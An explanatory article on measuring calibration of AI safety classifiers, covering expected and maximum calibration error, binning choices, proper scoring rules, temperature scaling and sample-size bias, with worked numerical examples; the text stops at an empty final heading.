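# Choosing calibration metrics for AI uncertainty estimates in safety evaluations

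## What does it mean for a stated probability to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and the frequencies with which the predicted events occur. A weather service is calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days for which it announced a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists were scoring such forecasts by the mid-twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in large numbers after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that modern networks classified images more accurately than their predecessors but assigned much too high a probability to their answers. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics, with roughly ten new ones appearing each year.

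Calibration matters when people act on a stated probability. Suppose a classifier reads each request sent to an AI system and states the probability that it is harmful. The operator sets the system to refuse requests above 0.9, send those between 0.2 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and answer the rest. Where to set the thresholds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If 1,000 requests a day receive a probability of 0.05, the operator expects to let through about 50 harmful ones. If 150 are actually harmful, the operator is taking three times the intended risk. The classifier's accuracy may not reveal this, because the classifier can still put most requests on the right side of every threshold. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) lists screening and triage among the settings where probabilities now drive decisions directly.

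### The definition and the curve

Write f(X) for the probability that the classifier states for a request X, and let Y be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that it states. Among all requests that receive 0.3, exactly 30% are harmful, and likewise at every other value. It is not enough for the averages to match. A classifier that states 0.05 on average, in traffic where 5% of requests are harmful, has what Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call global balance, and it could have that while giving the harmful requests the lowest probabilities of all.

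The calibration curve, c(p), is the left-hand side of the definition, taken as a function of p. A calibrated classifier's curve is the diagonal c(p) = p. The classifier in the example has c(0.05) = 0.15, which is well above the diagonal.

A reliability diagram estimates this curve from a test set. The evaluator groups predictions with similar stated probabilities and plots the share of harmful requests in each group against the group's mean stated probability. The curve depends only on the classifier and the population of requests it receives, but the diagram also depends on which requests are in the test set and how the evaluator grouped them. Lane illustrates this by drawing 500 random cases from a known curve. With ten groups, the diagram shows the curve's rough shape, with visible sampling error at each point. As Guo and colleagues point out, the standard diagram also doesn't show how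 many predictions are in each group. A large gap between stated probability and observed share may therefore affect half the requests or only a handful.

A system is overconfident when it states a higher probability of being right than the observed frequency supports, and underconfident when it states a lower one. When the horizontal axis shows confidence in the predicted class, overconfidence always puts the curve below the diagonal. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) mistakenly swaps the two sides. When the axis shows the probability of harm, an overconfident system can have points above the diagonal. For example, giving a request a 0.05 probability of harm amounts to predicting "harmless" with confidence 0.95. If 15% of such requests are harmful, the point lies above the diagonal, but the system is overconfident because it is right only 85% of the time.

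Guo and colleagues found a pattern of overconfidence in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a simple five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an average confidence far above its own. But in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that newer image classifiers were systematically underconfident on data like their training data. An evaluator therefore can't assume the direction of the error.

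### The distance from perfect calibration

True calibration error compresses the gap between the curve and the diagonal into one number, averaged over the whole population of requests. The L1 form averages the absolute gap:

E[ |f(X) − c(f(X))| ]

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, interpret this as the average probability mass by which the model is wrong. The L2 form, which Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, take as their main definition, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

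( E[ (f(X) − c(f(X)))² ] )^½

The L2 form is never smaller than the L1 form, as a short proof in the University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* shows. How much they differ depends on how the error is spread. A classifier that is wrong by 0.03 on every request scores 0.03 on both. One that is perfect on 90% of requests and wrong by 0.3 on the other 10% also has an L1 error of 0.03, but its L2 error is about 0.095. Choosing between them therefore means judging whether a large error on a few requests is worse than a small error on all of them, as it often is for safety.

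An evaluator cannot compute either number directly from a test set, because c(p) is not observed. If the classifier stated only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the evaluator could calculate the fraction of requests scored 0.3 that were harmful. But neural networks output long decimals. The value 0.3172 may occur once in 10,000 requests, so the observed frequency of harm at that value is either 0 or 1. If the evaluator put those frequencies into the L1 formula, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average error of 0.42 on requests that it scores near 0.3.

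More data alone would not solve this problem. Kumar and colleagues note that when the stated probabilities are continuous, estimating the curve is impossible without assuming that it is smooth, and that nobody can verify this assumption in practice. Every estimate has to use outcomes from requests with similar stated probabilities. Binned estimates average these outcomes over intervals, while other methods combine them differently, and this causes much of the disagreement between metrics.

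### Systems with more than two classes

A system that chooses among several classes states a probability for each one, and researchers have used "calibrated" to describe at least three different properties of these probabilities.

- Top-label calibration concerns only the class with the highest probability. Among predictions made with confidence 0.6, 60% should be correct. Guo and colleagues used this definition.
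- Class-wise calibration takes each class separately. Among all cases where class A receives 0.1, 10% should belong to class A, whatever the other classes received.
- Full-vector calibration requires that, among all cases with the same stated vector, the classes occur with exactly the stated frequencies.

In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) constructed a three-class system that has the first two properties but not the third. The system outputs six probability vectors equally often. Each row below shows one vector, with the true frequency of each class in brackets.

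| Class A: stated (true) | Class B: stated (true) | Class C: stated (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The system's confidence is always 0.6. Its top class is right with frequency 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 down the rows, which averages to 0.6, so top-label calibration is perfect. Class A is given probability 0.1 in the first two rows, and its true frequencies there, 0.2 and 0, average to 0.1. The errors cancel in the same way for every class at every predicted value, but no row's predicted probabilities all match the true frequencies. If class A stood for requests that would help someone carry out an attack, an operator who saw the first vector would face twice the stated risk,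 and one who saw the second would face none.

With only two classes, the class-wise and full-vector conditions coincide, but a classifier can meet the top-label condition and fail the other two. Vaicenavicius and colleagues write that all three coincide, which overlooks this exception. Suppose a classifier states a 0.9 probability of harm for half of all requests and 0.1 for the other half, and that 100% of the first half and 20% of the second are harmful. Its confidence is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time (100% on one half, 80% on the other), so it passes a top-label check. But the requests it rates 10% likely to be harmful are harmful twice that often. An evaluator of a two-class safety classifier should therefore check the stated probability of harm, not the classifier's confidence in the label it chose.

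The choice is harder with many classes. The less likely classes can be the ones that matter. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a physician who cares about the second or third most probable disease. Lane makes the same argument for full-vector calibration in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may be the severe one. But the number of possible vectors grows so fast with the number of classes that, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge, there is usually too little data to estimate the full calibration function, so evaluators use the weaker properties instead.

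### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Scoring rules are another way to judge probabilities, and they don't require estimating the curve. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the true probability is q minimizes their expected penalty by stating q, and strictly proper if stating q is the only way to do so.

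The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the system states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term on the right depends on p, so the minimum is at p = q. With q = 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating 1 costs 0.30. Had the rule used the absolute difference instead of the square, stating 0.7 would cost 0.42 and stating 1 only 0.30, and the rule would reward exaggeration.

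A good Brier score needs more than calibration, however. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that any strictly proper score splits into three parts, a result that forecasters already knew for the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the calibration curve, which is the square of the L2 true calibration error. The resolution term is the average squared distance between the curve and the base rate b, the overall share of harmful requests. It is large when the classifier separates requests into groups with very different rates of harm. The uncertainty term is b(1 − b), which no classifier can change.

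In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, requests come in two equally common kinds. Harm occurs in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, so the base rate is 0.5. Their classifier assigns every request a 0.5 probability of harm. The table adds two other classifiers for comparison.

| Stated for the two kinds | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
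| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The first classifier is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. The third can, so it has the better Brier score even though its probabilities are wrong by 0.3 on every request. Someone who compares systems by Brier score alone may therefore pick the one with worse calibration, or may pick one that cannot detect anything if they use only calibration error.

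Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the information available to the classifier. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado attribute only 0.09 of the first classifier's 0.25 to uncertainty that would remain after making full use of the request. The other 0.16 is due to information in the request that the score does not reflect. A calibration curve cannot show this loss, because two groups with very different rates of harm can receive the same stated probability and still match it on average.

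To compute the three parts from real data, the evaluator again has to group predictions or fit a curve. Lane observes that when every stated probability in the test set is different, resolution and uncertainty cancel, so the calibration term equals the whole score.

Training on a proper score does not guarantee calibrated output either, as Nixon and colleagues stress. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still lower its training penalty by becoming more confident, and its accuracy on new examples does not justify that confidence.

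### Recalibration and temperature scaling

Recalibration adjusts a trained system's stated probabilities without retraining it, usually by fitting a function from old probabilities to new ones on held-out data. It changes only the calibration term. In the table above, replacing 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.4 with 0.1 turns the third classifier into the second, but no such replacement can turn the first into the second. The simplest widely used method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides the network's raw class scores by a single number T before they are converted to probabilities. T is chosen to minimise the logarithmic score, which is a proper score, on the held-out data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more uniform, and a T below 1 makes them less so. With two classes and T = 2, for example, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75. Accuracy doesn't change,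 because the order of the classes stays the same.

On the 110-layer network, fitting this one parameter cut a binned estimate of calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Hekler and colleagues saw a similar improvement, from 0.094 to 0.016, in ConvNeXt, one of the newer underconfident networks. But when they severely corrupted the test images, temperature scaling left another recent network, EVA, worse calibrated than no adjustment did, by 0.034 at the highest severity. Recalibrating a safety classifier on last month's requests is therefore weak evidence that its probabilities will be calibrated when users start sending new kinds of requests.

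## How do equal-width and equal-count bins measure calibration error?

A binned metric estimates the calibration curve by pooling predictions that have similar stated probabilities. The most common one is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator computes it in four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. The usual number, according to Lane, is 10, 15 or 20.
2. Put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
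3. In each bin, calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are right.
4. Average the absolute gaps between the two, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

With n_b predictions in bin b and N in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Maximum calibration error (MCE) uses the same bins but keeps only the largest gap:

MCE = max_b |acc(b) − conf(b)|

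Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE and MCE for binary classifiers in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They used both metrics again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later authors usually cite. In one of the 2015 paper's simulations, a classifier classified 99% of cases correctly but had an ECE of 0.14 and an MCE of 0.35.

Guo and colleagues suggest MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst error may matter more than the average one. But MCE doesn't account for how many predictions the worst bin contains. If one prediction with confidence 0.55 is alone in its bin, the gap in that bin is 0.45 or 0.55, so MCE is at least 0.45 however good the system is. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves MCE out of its evaluation for this reason. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across 1,248 patient subgroups, found a mean MCE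 of 0.341, about five times the mean ECE, and concluded that the models were badly wrong in some range of probabilities. That may be true, but we can't tell from MCE alone whether the gaps reflect real errors or chance in nearly empty bins.

Naeini and colleagues compared the mean stated probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases. Guo and colleagues, who needed a metric for many classes, compared confidence in the top class with accuracy. The two versions can give different results even with only two classes. The previous section's two-class example, which passes a top-label check but misstates the probability of harm, has an ECE of 0 in Guo's version and 0.1 in Naeini's older version. The older version is therefore the right one for a harmful-request classifier.

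### Metrics that cover every class

Nixon and colleagues objected that Guo's version of ECE ignores every probability except the highest. Their static calibration error bins the probabilities of each class separately and averages over the K classes:

SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) · |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

Here n_bk is the number of cases whose probability for class k falls in bin b, conf(b,k) is the mean of those probabilities, and acc(b,k) is the share of those cases that belong to class k. Other authors call this formula class-wise ECE.

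Adaptive calibration error (ACE) replaces the equal-width bins with R equal-count bins. For each class, the evaluator sorts the cases by their stated probability for that class and cuts the list into R parts of the same size:

ACE = (1/KR) Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|

The weights disappear because every bin holds the same number of cases.

When there are many classes, most of the probabilities are tiny, and their small gaps pull the average down. Suppose a classifier chooses among 100 equally common classes. It always gives its top class 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 99. It is right 80% of the time in every class, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other classes. ECE is 0.1. For any one class, only 1% of the stated probabilities are 0.9, so the gap of 0.1 adds just 0.001 to the class's error. The other 99% are about 0.001, where the true frequency is about 0.002,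 which adds another 0.001. The static calibration error is therefore 0.002, a fiftieth of the ECE. ACE with ten bins is about 0.0018.

To fix this, Nixon and colleagues propose thresholded ACE, which applies the ACE formula after discarding every probability below a cut-off such as 0.01. In the example, only the 0.9s remain, and the result is again 0.1. According to Lane, Nixon and colleagues recommend this version for problems with more than 100 classes.

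However, the cut-off can hide the errors that matter most. If a system gives a dangerous class a probability of 0.001 and the true frequency is 0.009, the risk is nine times the predicted value, but a cut-off of 0.01 removes those predictions. Nixon and colleagues themselves note that the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 may matter far more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301. Thresholding can also leave only a narrow range of probabilities to examine. On the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the lowest thresholded bin often started at 0.99 or higher because the network had fitted nearly every example.

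### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Nixon and colleagues constructed a test set of 1,000 classifier predictions to show how badly ECE can fail. The 450 predictions with confidence 0.52 are all wrong, and the 550 with confidence 0.58 are all right.

With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean confidence is (450 × 0.52 + 550 × 0.58) / 1,000 = 0.553, and the accuracy is 550 / 1,000 = 0.55. ECE and MCE both equal the difference, 0.003.

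With twenty equal-width bins, an edge at 0.55 separates the two groups. The 450 wrong predictions have a gap of 0.52 − 0 = 0.52, and the 550 right ones have a gap of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. ECE is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

With two equal-count bins, each bin holds 500 predictions. The lower bin contains all 450 wrong predictions and 50 of the correct ones. Its mean confidence is (450 × 0.52 + 50 × 0.58) / 500 = 0.526 and its accuracy is 50 / 500 = 0.1, so the gap is 0.426. The upper bin contains 500 correct predictions with confidence 0.58, so its gap is 0.42. The average gap is 0.423.

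If the test set represents the whole population, the true calibration error (L1) is 0.465. Ten equal-width bins miss nearly all of it because the overconfident and underconfident groups offset each other before the evaluator takes the absolute value. The L2 norm does not help, since it squares the gap after the errors have cancelled. The static calibration error, which is computed for each class, is also 0.003 with ten bins.

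In Nixon and colleagues' code, the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.48 in the 450 cases that belong to it and 0.42 in the 550 that do not. If that class means "harmful", an operator who refuses requests above 0.5 lets all 450 harmful requests through. A threshold of 0.45 would have refused all 450 and allowed the other 550.

This cancellation can only shrink the measured error, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values (the triangle inequality). *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) uses this inequality to prove that, with unlimited data, binned ECE never exceeds the true calibration error. For the same reason, splitting a bin in two never lowers ECE, even on a finite test set. Going from ten bins to twenty splits every bin, so ECE can only rise or stay the same. Going from ten to fifteen moves most of the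 edges, so ECE can rise or fall.

An evaluator can't keep splitting bins indefinitely, because each bin would eventually hold a single prediction, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would then show a large error. A finite test set also biases the measured error upward, and this bias grows with the number of bins.

### Crowded bins and wide bins

Cancellation is a practical risk because most of a confident system's predictions fall in the same part of the confidence scale. The highest of K probabilities can't be below 1/K, so with two classes the lower half of the scale is always empty. Neural networks also tend to output probabilities close to 1. Nixon and colleagues observe that with 10 to 20 equal-width bins, only one or two typically determine most of the ECE.

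Equal-count bins are narrow where predictions are dense. If 90% of predictions have a confidence above 0.9, about nine of ten equal-count bins cover that range, compared with one of ten equal-width bins. Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* that equal-count bins become wide where there are few data. A wide bin can mix predictions that have little in common.

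A constructed classifier with 10,000 predictions shows both problems:

| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 500 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 500 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.91 | 4,500 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 4,500 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

With ten equal-width bins, the predictions at 0.55 and 0.85 fall in separate bins, but the other 9,000 all fall in the top bin. That bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it shows no calibration error, even though predictions made with 99% confidence are wrong 7% of the time.

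Ten equal-count bins hold 1,000 predictions each. The lowest bin combines the predictions at 0.55 with those at 0.85. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the gap of 0.20 disappears. Eight of the other nine bins contain only predictions at 0.91 or only predictions at 0.99, and they show the gap of 0.06. The remaining bin is half 0.91s and half 0.99s, and their errors cancel.

| Binning | L1 error | L2 error | Largest gap |
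|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bins | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| Ten equal-count bins | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Each confidence value separately | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.20 |

Both binning methods understate the error, and which one gives the higher estimate depends on the norm. If an operator sends the predictions at 0.55 and 0.85 to human reviewers, the equal-count result makes those predictions look better calibrated than they are.

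Nixon and colleagues acknowledge the problem of wide bins and suggest either dropping predictions that are far from their neighbours or using a very large number of equal-count bins, though the second makes each bin's estimate noisier. Lane describes another compromise, region-balanced ECE, which gives equal weight to every equal-width bin that contains a minimum number of predictions and ignores the sparser bins.

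The two binning methods often give similar results on real systems. *KAISEN* computed ECE both ways with ten bins and reported an average of 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins. In one subgroup, however, the two values differed by 0.069, as much as the average equal-width ECE.

### The choices behind a reported number

An ECE of 0.03 means little until the evaluator says how they computed it. Nixon and colleagues varied five properties with two options each, which gives 32 different metrics before anyone chooses the number of bins. The main choices are these:

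- **Bin edges.** Besides equal widths and equal counts, the evaluator must decide which bin includes the edge itself. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper edge but not their lower one, so a stated probability of exactly 0 belongs to no bin. This never happens with top-class confidence, but it can when a system states a 0% probability of harm.
- **Number of bins.** Most authors simply pick one. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, instead derives the number from the size of the test set, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions.
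- **Norm.** The evaluator can combine the bins' gaps in the L1 form, as standard ECE does, or in the L2 form.
- **Top class or all classes.** If the evaluator includes all classes, they must also decide whether to bin each class separately or pool all the probabilities together.
- **Cut-off.** The evaluator may keep every probability or discard those below 0.01, 0.001 or some other value.

Bin edges matter most when many predictions have the same value. In the cancellation example, 550 of the 1,000 predictions are tied at the median confidence of 0.58. A program that assigns predictions to two "equal-count" bins by comparing them with the median must put all 550 in the same bin. If the lower bin includes its upper edge, all 1,000 predictions fall in that bin and ECE is 0.003. If it doesn't, the 550 tied predictions go in the upper bin, the other 450 go in the lower bin, and ECE is 0.465.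 Cutting the sorted list in half instead gives an ECE of 0.423.

Ties are common when a language model states its confidence in words, because it tends to repeat a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared equal-width and equal-count ECE on the same answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two values differed by up to 0.037 when the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but typically by less than 0.01 when they used a scale from 0 to 20.

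Readers often can't tell from a metric's name which kind of bin was used. Naeini and colleagues originally defined ECE with predictions "sorted and partitioned" into ten bins, which could describe either kind. A follow-up, *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015), describes partitioning the interval from 0 to 1, which sounds more like equal widths. Guo and colleagues then specified equal widths, and most later work copied them. But *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 screening study, reports "ECE" and "MCE" computed with 15 equal-count bins.

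The same abbreviation can also refer to different metrics. In *h-calibration*, ACE stands for average calibration error, an unweighted mean over equal-width bins, so a nearly empty bin counts as much as a full one. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also averages ACE evenly over non-empty bins, and found that ACE depended more on the number of bins than ECE did. MCE can mean marginal calibration error, a class-wise metric. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) avoids some of this confusion by using separate names for the four combinations of equal-width or equal-count bins with top-class or class-wise scoring.

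### Jumps at bin edges

A binned metric can change abruptly when stated probabilities barely move. The reason is easiest to see if the formula for ECE is rewritten as

ECE = (1/N) Σ_b |Σ_{i in b} (y_i − p_i)|

where p_i is the confidence of prediction i and y_i is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Errors of opposite sign cancel if they are in the same bin and add up if they are in different bins. When a prediction crosses an edge, its error leaves one sum and joins another all at once, however small the change in p_i.

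Lane warns that a small change to a single confidence value could have a large effect on ECE. For the standard L1 form, this is true only of small test sets. Changing one confidence value affects at most two bins. In each, it changes the difference between total confidence and the number of correct predictions by at most 1, so ECE changes by at most 2/N, or 0.002 with N = 1,000 predictions. MCE can change much more, even on a large test set. If a wrong prediction at 0.501 is alone in its bin, lowering it to 0.499 can move it into a bin with hundreds of others, which removes a gap of 0.501.

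ECE changes much more when many predictions cross a bin edge together. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. The system states a probability of 0.499 for the first kind, in which the event never occurs, and 0.501 for the second, in which it always occurs. With ten equal-width bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the two kinds, and ECE (in the older, two-class version) is 0.499. With eleven bins, both kinds fall in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and ECE is 0. ECE keeps alternating between these values as the number of bins changes from even to odd. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) plotted ECE for every number of bins from 1 to 100 on 1,000 simulated cases and found the same alternation. Equal-count bins don't remove the problem. Two of them give 0.499, and three give about 0.33 because the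 middle bin mixes the two kinds.

Lowering the stated probability of 0.501 to 0.4999 is a change no operator would notice. But with the same ten equal-width bins, it puts both kinds in one bin, and ECE drops from 0.499 to less than 0.001.

Binning is only partly responsible for the jumps, because the true calibration error jumps too. It is 0.499 when the system states 0.499 and 0.501, and 0 when the system states 0.5 for everything. Finer bins therefore can't remove the jumps. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) identifies this discontinuity as one of two main faults of the definition, along with the difficulty of estimating the error.

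Błasiok and colleagues recommend that evaluators who must use bins shift all the edges together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result. With bins 0.1 wide, a random edge falls between 0.499 and 0.501 only 2% of the time. The binned error averaged over many shifts is about 0.01, and adding the width makes it about 0.11. This sum is an upper bound on the average distance between the system's probabilities and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated system. The bound is loose because it can never be lower than the bin width, so with ten bins even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score about 0.1.

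## How large a test set does a calibration estimate need?

The worked examples so far treated the test set as the whole population. A real test set is a sample, so confidence and accuracy differ by chance even when the system is perfectly calibrated. ECE counts these differences as calibration error.

### Why a perfectly calibrated system gets a positive ECE

A bin might hold ten predictions, each made with confidence 0.9, from a system that is right 90% of the time in the long run. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 if nine are right and 0.1 if eight or ten are right. Because the gap is never negative, samples with too many right answers don't cancel out samples with too few, and the average gap is positive.

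The binomial distribution gives its size. The accuracy of n predictions that are each right with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

0.8 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

ECE is a weighted average of the bins' gaps, so if every bin has the same n and a similar p, the expected ECE has the same value. With 15 equal-count bins, 200 test cases put about 13 predictions in each bin, and 2,000 put about 133. The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated system:

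| Test cases | All confidences near 0.9 | All confidences near 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

Halving this bias takes four times as many cases, and using four times as many bins doubles it. The bias also distorts comparisons between systems. With the same number of cases, the system with confidences near 0.6 has an expected ECE about 60% higher than the other, although both are perfectly calibrated.

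The bias shrinks when the true error is large. If a bin's true gap is several standard deviations wide, sampling error raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average is nearly right. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) confirmed by simulation that the bias is largest for well-calibrated models. With 200 cases, an ECE of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With 5,000 cases, ECE could still be 2 percentage points too high for a perfectly calibrated model. ECE therefore tends to understate how much a good recalibration method helps, because the bias grows as the method removes the true error.

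### Wide bins hide error

Using fewer bins reduces this bias but brings back the cancellation described in the previous section. The L2 form can also underestimate the error when nothing cancels. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are perfectly calibrated and the other half are overconfident by 0.2. The bin's gap is 0.1, which is also the true L1 error. The true L2 error is √(0.5 × 0.2²), or about 0.14, but the binned L2 estimate is still 0.1.

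Sampling error raises ECE and averaging within bins lowers it, so a reported value may be too high or too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimises the bias grows with the size of the test set. But this number also depends on the confidence distribution and on the calibration curve, which the evaluator doesn't know.

### Simulations with a known true error

On real data, an evaluator can't check an estimator against the true calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues therefore built simulated classifiers for which they could calculate it:

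1. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers. Eight were trained on CIFAR-100 or its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10, and two on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For each image, they recorded the confidence in the top class and whether that class was right.
2. For each classifier, they fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences. They also fitted several candidate formulas for the calibration curve and kept the one with the best fit after a penalty for extra parameters.
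3. From the two fitted curves, they calculated the true L2 calibration error.
4. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets of a given size from the curves, applied each estimator to them, and compared the average estimate with the true error.

The fitted curves only approximate the real classifiers. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ECE was 6.7% on the real outputs and averaged 8.4% on the simulated ones. Across the ten classifiers, the two values differed by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of estimators within the simulation, where the true error is known exactly, but the bias may differ in size for the original networks.

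Every binned estimator tested had less bias with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins. With equal-width bins, predictions crowd into the high-confidence bins, as described in the previous section, and the few left in the lower bins give noisy estimates. Equal-count bins had a smaller advantage on ImageNet, where the confidences were more spread out.

### The debiased estimator

Forecasting researchers proposed a correction in 2012 that estimates the sampling bias and subtracts it. It uses the squared gap, because the bias then has a simple form. If every prediction in a bin has the same confidence, the measured squared gap averages the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the accuracy. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

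1. Calculate each bin's squared gap.
2. Estimate the sampling variance of the bin's accuracy as acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1), and subtract it.
3. Average the results over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.
4. Take the square root, or report 0 if the average is negative.

Suppose 16 of 20 predictions with confidence 0.9 are right. The squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01 and the estimated variance is 0.8 × 0.2/19 = 0.0084. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.0016, so most of the apparent error is what chance would produce. If 18 are right, the gap is 0 and the corrected value is −0.0047. Negative values like this balance the bins where chance produced a large gap, so for a perfectly calibrated system the average in step 3 is zero in expectation. Step 4 adds back a little upward bias because it sets negative averages to 0. The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin.

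### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different estimator, which lets the data set the number of bins:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence and cut the list into two equal-count bins.
2. Check that accuracy does not fall from the lower bin to the higher one.
3. If it doesn't, cut the list into three bins, then four, and so on, and repeat the check each time.
4. At the first number of bins where accuracy falls between neighbours, go back to the previous number and calculate the calibration error with it.

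A sensible system should be right more often when it is more confident. If accuracy drops from one bin to the next bin up in confidence, the bins are probably so small that the drop is due to chance.

With equal-count bins, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.35 percentage points on the realistic curves, compared with 0.50 for the debiased estimator. The difference was largest on small test sets. When the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, the debiased estimator had less bias. In that case the best number of bins is four or fewer, and the sweep usually chose more. The sweep is therefore the better choice when an evaluator expects noticeable miscalibration, and the debiased estimator is better for checking a system after recalibration.

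That advice has a weakness for safety work, because the sweep assumes that the calibration curve rises and the debiased estimator doesn't. Every curve in the simulations rises, so they don't test the sweep on a curve that falls. In the previous section's constructed classifier with four confidence values, predictions at 0.91 were right 97% of the time and those at 0.99 only 93%. If outcomes are spread evenly among tied predictions, the sweep stops at two bins and gives an estimate of 0.048, while the true L2 error is 0.085. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training for maximum likelihood should produce a rising curve, but they assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data. Users who deliberately try to get past a safety classifier violate that assumption.

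### Choosing a recalibration method

A biased estimate does harm when it leads to a wrong choice. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods: temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). For each metric, they recorded which method scored best and whether that method also had the lowest true error, as estimated from fitted curves.

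Standard ECE agreed with the reference in 3 of 10 cases, about the same as picking one of the three methods at random, which would agree 3.3 times on average. The sweep agreed in 7 of 10, including all three cases where ECE did. Neither agreed on the two ImageNet networks. However, ten classifiers trained on only three datasets are a small sample, and the reference also relies on rising curves, which may favour the sweep.

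### What a test set can detect

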